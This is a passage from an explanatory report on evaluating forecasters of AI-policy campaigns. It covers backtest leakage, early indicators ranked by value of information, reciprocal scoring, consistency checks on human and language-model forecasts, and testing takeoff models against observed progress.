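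The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. In a backtest run in 2025, the answer had to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, if a backtest run today includes "Will Congress cap research compute before 2030?", a model can infer that Congress has already done so. To prevent this, the funder should use only questions for which every possible answer could be known by now. As with base rates, she should also draw her cases from a complete list of campaigns, including those that made no progress.

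Testers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cut-off. Zhang and Stadie tried this on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cut-off, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still showed apparent leakage, because models legitimately have more information about events close to their cut-off than about later ones.

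A better check compares the model with an older one whose training data predates all the outcomes. Suppose the new model's average Brier score is 0.15 on campaigns decided before its cut-off and 0.20 on later ones, while the older model scores 0.20 and 0.22. The older model does 0.02 worse on the later campaigns, which suggests that they are harder by that amount. The new model does 0.05 worse, so the estimated effect of leakage is the remaining 0.03, and its estimated score on the earlier campaigns without leakage is 0.18. This assumes that both models lose accuracy at the same rate as events get further from their cut-offs, which may not hold if the older model is much weaker.

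A forecaster who passes a clean backtest can probably estimate how likely a campaign is to succeed, at least in the legislatures and years that the test covered. Passing is much weaker evidence that the forecaster can estimate uplift, because each past campaign had only one budget, and it is no evidence that they can estimate delay.

### Early indicators

The funder can also score forecasts of events that come before the final outcome. She has to wait a few months for the answers, but nobody can have memorised them. For the waiting-period campaign, she might ask about the following events.

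| Event | Deadline | Part of the forecast it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Members of both parties introduce a bill with the 60-day rule | 31 March 2027 | Whether the campaign finds sponsors |
| A second frontier company adopts a wait of at least 14 days | 30 April 2027 | What companies would do without a law |
| A congressional committee approves the bill | 30 June 2027 | Whether the bill can pass |
| An auditor finds that a company spends less than half its compute on capability research | 30 September 2027 | How companies divide their compute |

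Many of these events have a fair chance of happening, so we can use them to tell good forecasters from bad ones much faster than we could with a treaty that has a 1% chance. But they are useful only if they have some bearing on the final outcome.

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees to find such events. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the risk, then named earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate substantially. The institute's staff turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each one, and the staff used these forecasts to help choose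 a shorter list for closer study.

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on how far an answer would move the final forecast and how likely that answer is. If *p* is the current forecast, its uncertainty is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

Suppose an indicator has a probability *c*, and the forecast would become *p*₁ if it happened and *p*₀ if it didn't. The share of the uncertainty that the indicator is expected to remove is

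1 − [*c* × *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*) × *H*(*p*₀)] ÷ *H*(*p*).

A forecaster might give the waiting period a 10% chance of being in force by the deadline. She thinks a committee has a 20% chance of approving the bill by June. Approval would raise her forecast to 40%, and no approval would lower it to 2.5%. Learning the result would remove, on average, about 30% of her uncertainty. An endorsement by the Speaker of the House might raise her forecast to 80%, but if she gives it only a 1% chance, learning whether it happened would remove only about 4% on average. The committee vote is therefore the better indicator, even though an endorsement would raise her forecast more.

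In the AI study, questions that came from interviews and resolved by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms. The superforecasters' top two questions overall were whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, and whether AI systems would cut many people off from things such as their money, the vote or the internet. These removed 6.3% and 3.6% of the uncertainty, while a popular question about restrictions on compute removed 0.13%.

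That last result should not discourage a pause campaigner much. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at about 0.25%, while the experts put it at 17%. No more than eight superforecasters rated any question, so one person's strong opinion could put a question near the top. McCaslin and colleagues advise against relying heavily on the rankings. They also found the method laborious and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. Metaculus has opened four of the most informative indicators to the public, with paired forecasts of extinction for each.

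The funder would replace extinction with an outcome of her own, such as the statute being in force before the milestone. She can then test the links in the tree as well as the indicators. In January, she asks each forecaster what they will forecast if the committee approves the bill. If the committee approves it in June, she asks for their current forecast. A forecaster who said 40% in January and says 15% in June has either learned something else in the meantime or didn't understand their own reasoning.

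Accurate forecasts of early indicators don't guarantee accurate forecasts of later steps, since someone who predicts committee votes well may know little about AI research. Indicators also become less informative if the funder pays campaigners for reaching them. A campaign that needs ten signatures for its next grant will look for the ten that are easiest to get, and these may be weak evidence about the chance of a law.

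### Rewarding forecasters for agreeing

Reciprocal scoring tries to reward forecasters for carefully estimating the delay itself, which backtests and indicators can't do, by paying them for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The organisers divide the forecasters into two teams that don't communicate, and each person earns more the closer her answer is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

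The method can reward forecasters who do no work. If everyone expects the others to say "no delay" without thinking, saying "no delay" earns the full prize. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) argues that forecasters stop profiting from this if they know that at least one of them always works hard. The organisers can make hard work more likely by choosing people with good records and making them explain their reasoning to teammates.

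Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked them to predict figures for the end of June 2021, such as the price of oil and the number of new Covid cases in New York. One group could win money for accuracy, another could win it for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the control group could win it only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. When the researchers scored the full range of each forecast instead of the middle estimate, the group paid for matching did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy.

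The result shows that people will work for this kind of reward. It is weaker evidence that they will answer a question about delay correctly, because they can look up last week's oil price but have no past case of a similar law affecting superintelligence to consult.

The second experiment was closer to the funder's problem. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid that year under existing policy and under 13 alternatives. They had to assume that the government imposed each policy immediately and that nothing else changed at first, which avoids the confounding that affects ordinary conditional forecasts. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected the best option, which combined a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, to save more than 40,000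 lives.

Agreement did not make the forecasts accurate. The forecasters' median for deaths in 2020 without new policies was 280,000, and the reported total was about 379,000. The gap was roughly double the number of lives they expected the best option to save. They may still have judged the policies' effects correctly, since an error in the baseline can cancel out when one forecast is subtracted from another. But several later studies found only weak support for the stay-at-home order, which the forecasters ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that most American orders were looser than the one in the experiment. They also cite later research that is consistent with the low rankings for contact tracing and a ban on large gatherings.

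Two teams that had read Lifland's estimate for a waiting period could agree almost perfectly and still both be wrong. A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't also has a reason to leave it out of their forecast. In an anonymous survey after the Covid experiment, seven of the 19 respondents said their reported forecasts had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, though usually not by much.

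Karger and colleagues suggest using larger teams to reduce this problem. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding a useful article, the team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. Larger teams help with public information, but not with what an employee knows about her company's unreleased model. Disagreement between the teams is more informative than agreement. If one team forecasts a delay of two months and the other forecasts nine, at least one of them is wrong, and the funder knows which estimate to ask about.

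### Checking that the answers fit together

A single forecaster's probabilities must be consistent across conditions, budgets and deadlines. In this invented example, a forecaster answers eight questions about the 60-day statute at different times. The table shows her answers and two ways to make them consistent.

| Question | First answers | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes into force by the end of 2027 without the grant | 10% | 10% | 10% |
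| Comes into force by the end of 2027 with the grant | 13% | 15% | 13% |
| Increase in that chance due to the grant | 5 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Congress enacts it by the end of 2027 with the grant | 12% | 18% | 15% |
| Comes into force by the end of 2028 with the grant | 11% | 22% | 20% |
| Major AI incident | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Comes into force by the end of 2027 with the grant, if there is an incident | 60% | 60% | 47% |
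| Comes into force by the end of 2027 with the grant, if there is no incident | 7% | 7% | 7% |

The first answers contain four contradictions. The grant raises the chance from 10% to 13%, which is an increase of three points, but she says five. A statute can't come into force unless Congress enacts it, so 13% can't be right if the chance of enactment is 12%. The chance can't fall from 13% to 11% when the deadline moves back a year. Finally, her answers about an incident imply

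0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 7% = 15%,

when her direct answer was 13%. Logic does not require a larger budget to raise the chance, since a campaign can backfire.

Both repairs remove all four contradictions, but with an average delay of 1.8 months, Repair A implies a cost of $10 million per month of delay and Repair B about $17 million. To choose between them, the forecaster has to go back to her reasons. If she based the 60% on a careful study of how Congress reacted to past scandals, and the 13% was a quick guess, she should choose Repair A. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) makes a similar case for reconciling language models' forecasts by examining the evidence and reasoning behind each one.

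*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a contradiction by the risk-free profit a bettor could make from it. For example, a bettor could pay this forecaster 11 cents for a contract on the statute coming into force by the end of 2028, and sell her a contract on it coming into force by the end of 2027 for 13 cents. The bettor keeps at least two cents whatever happens, because if the 2027 contract pays out, so does the 2028 one.

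The researchers applied ten such rules to language models of the time. When they asked OpenAI's o1-mini separately for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not, the two answers added up to clearly more or less than 100% in more than half of the cases. The conditional test, in which the chance of one event times the chance of a second given the first must equal the chance of both, was the most useful guide to accuracy. On two sets of questions, models' errors on this test had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with their Brier scores. Some other tests had almost no connection with accuracy. The researchers tested only a small set of models, and the better ones may simply do better at everything.

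Consistent forecasts are not necessarily accurate. A model that answered 50% to every question would pass several of the consistency tests. When Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automatically adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule, the forecasts broke that rule less often but did not reliably become more accurate. Training for accuracy, however, does seem to improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites research in which rewarding models for correct forecasts also reduced their contradictions, although nobody had trained them to be consistent.

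Whether the funder asks related questions together or separately also matters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models gave very consistent forecasts for the possible outcomes of a single event, such as Bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 or above $220,000. But contradictions are common when a model answers related questions separately. The funder should ask the questions separately to test a forecaster, then show the forecaster all the answers together when she wants them revised to be consistent.

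### Checking takeoff models against events

Simulation models need a separate test because their estimates of delay depend on how they represent AI research. The simplest test is to compare their earlier predictions with later measurements. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues judged that events were moving at roughly 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. The newer AI Futures Model has instead underestimated the pace of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed that the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling every 5.5 months, but new data led them to cut this to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Task length grows 4.5-fold in a year if it doubles every 5.5 months, and 8-fold if it doubles every 4 months. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The model also underestimated how much AI would speed up research at Anthropic by November.

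Modellers who adjust their model after every surprise can always make it fit the past, so a fair test uses predictions they fixed in advance. The funder could ask each model's builders to publish forecasts now for June 2027, covering the length of tasks AI can complete, the speed-up from AI and companies' compute use. She should then score those original forecasts, even if the builders have since improved the model.

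A model that passes this test may still be wrong about a policy's effect. Suppose compute and AI labour have both doubled every year, and two models fit the resulting progress equally well. Model A attributes all of the progress to compute, while Model B attributes half to compute and half to AI labour. Both predict that the milestone is 12 months away, but their forecasts differ if a rule halves the growth rate of either input.

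| Rule | Milestone in model A | Milestone in model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | month 12 | month 12 |
| Halves the growth of compute | month 24 | month 16 |
| Halves the growth of AI labour | month 12 | month 16 |

If nobody adopts a rule and the milestone arrives in month 12, both models will have predicted the date perfectly. But the first rule would delay the milestone by 12 months in model A and 4 months in model B, while the second would cause no delay in model A and a 4-month delay in model B. Past data can't distinguish between the models because the two inputs always grew together.

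Separating the effects of the two inputs requires cases where one input changed and the other didn't. A company that suddenly couldn't buy chips while its AI systems kept improving would be one such case. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run is less helpful because its modelled effect is far too small to detect.

A company could run a more direct experiment by randomly assigning some research teams to its newest model and others to the previous one, then comparing how quickly they finish similar work. This would measure how much using an older model slows research, but not how the slowdown builds up over several generations of models.
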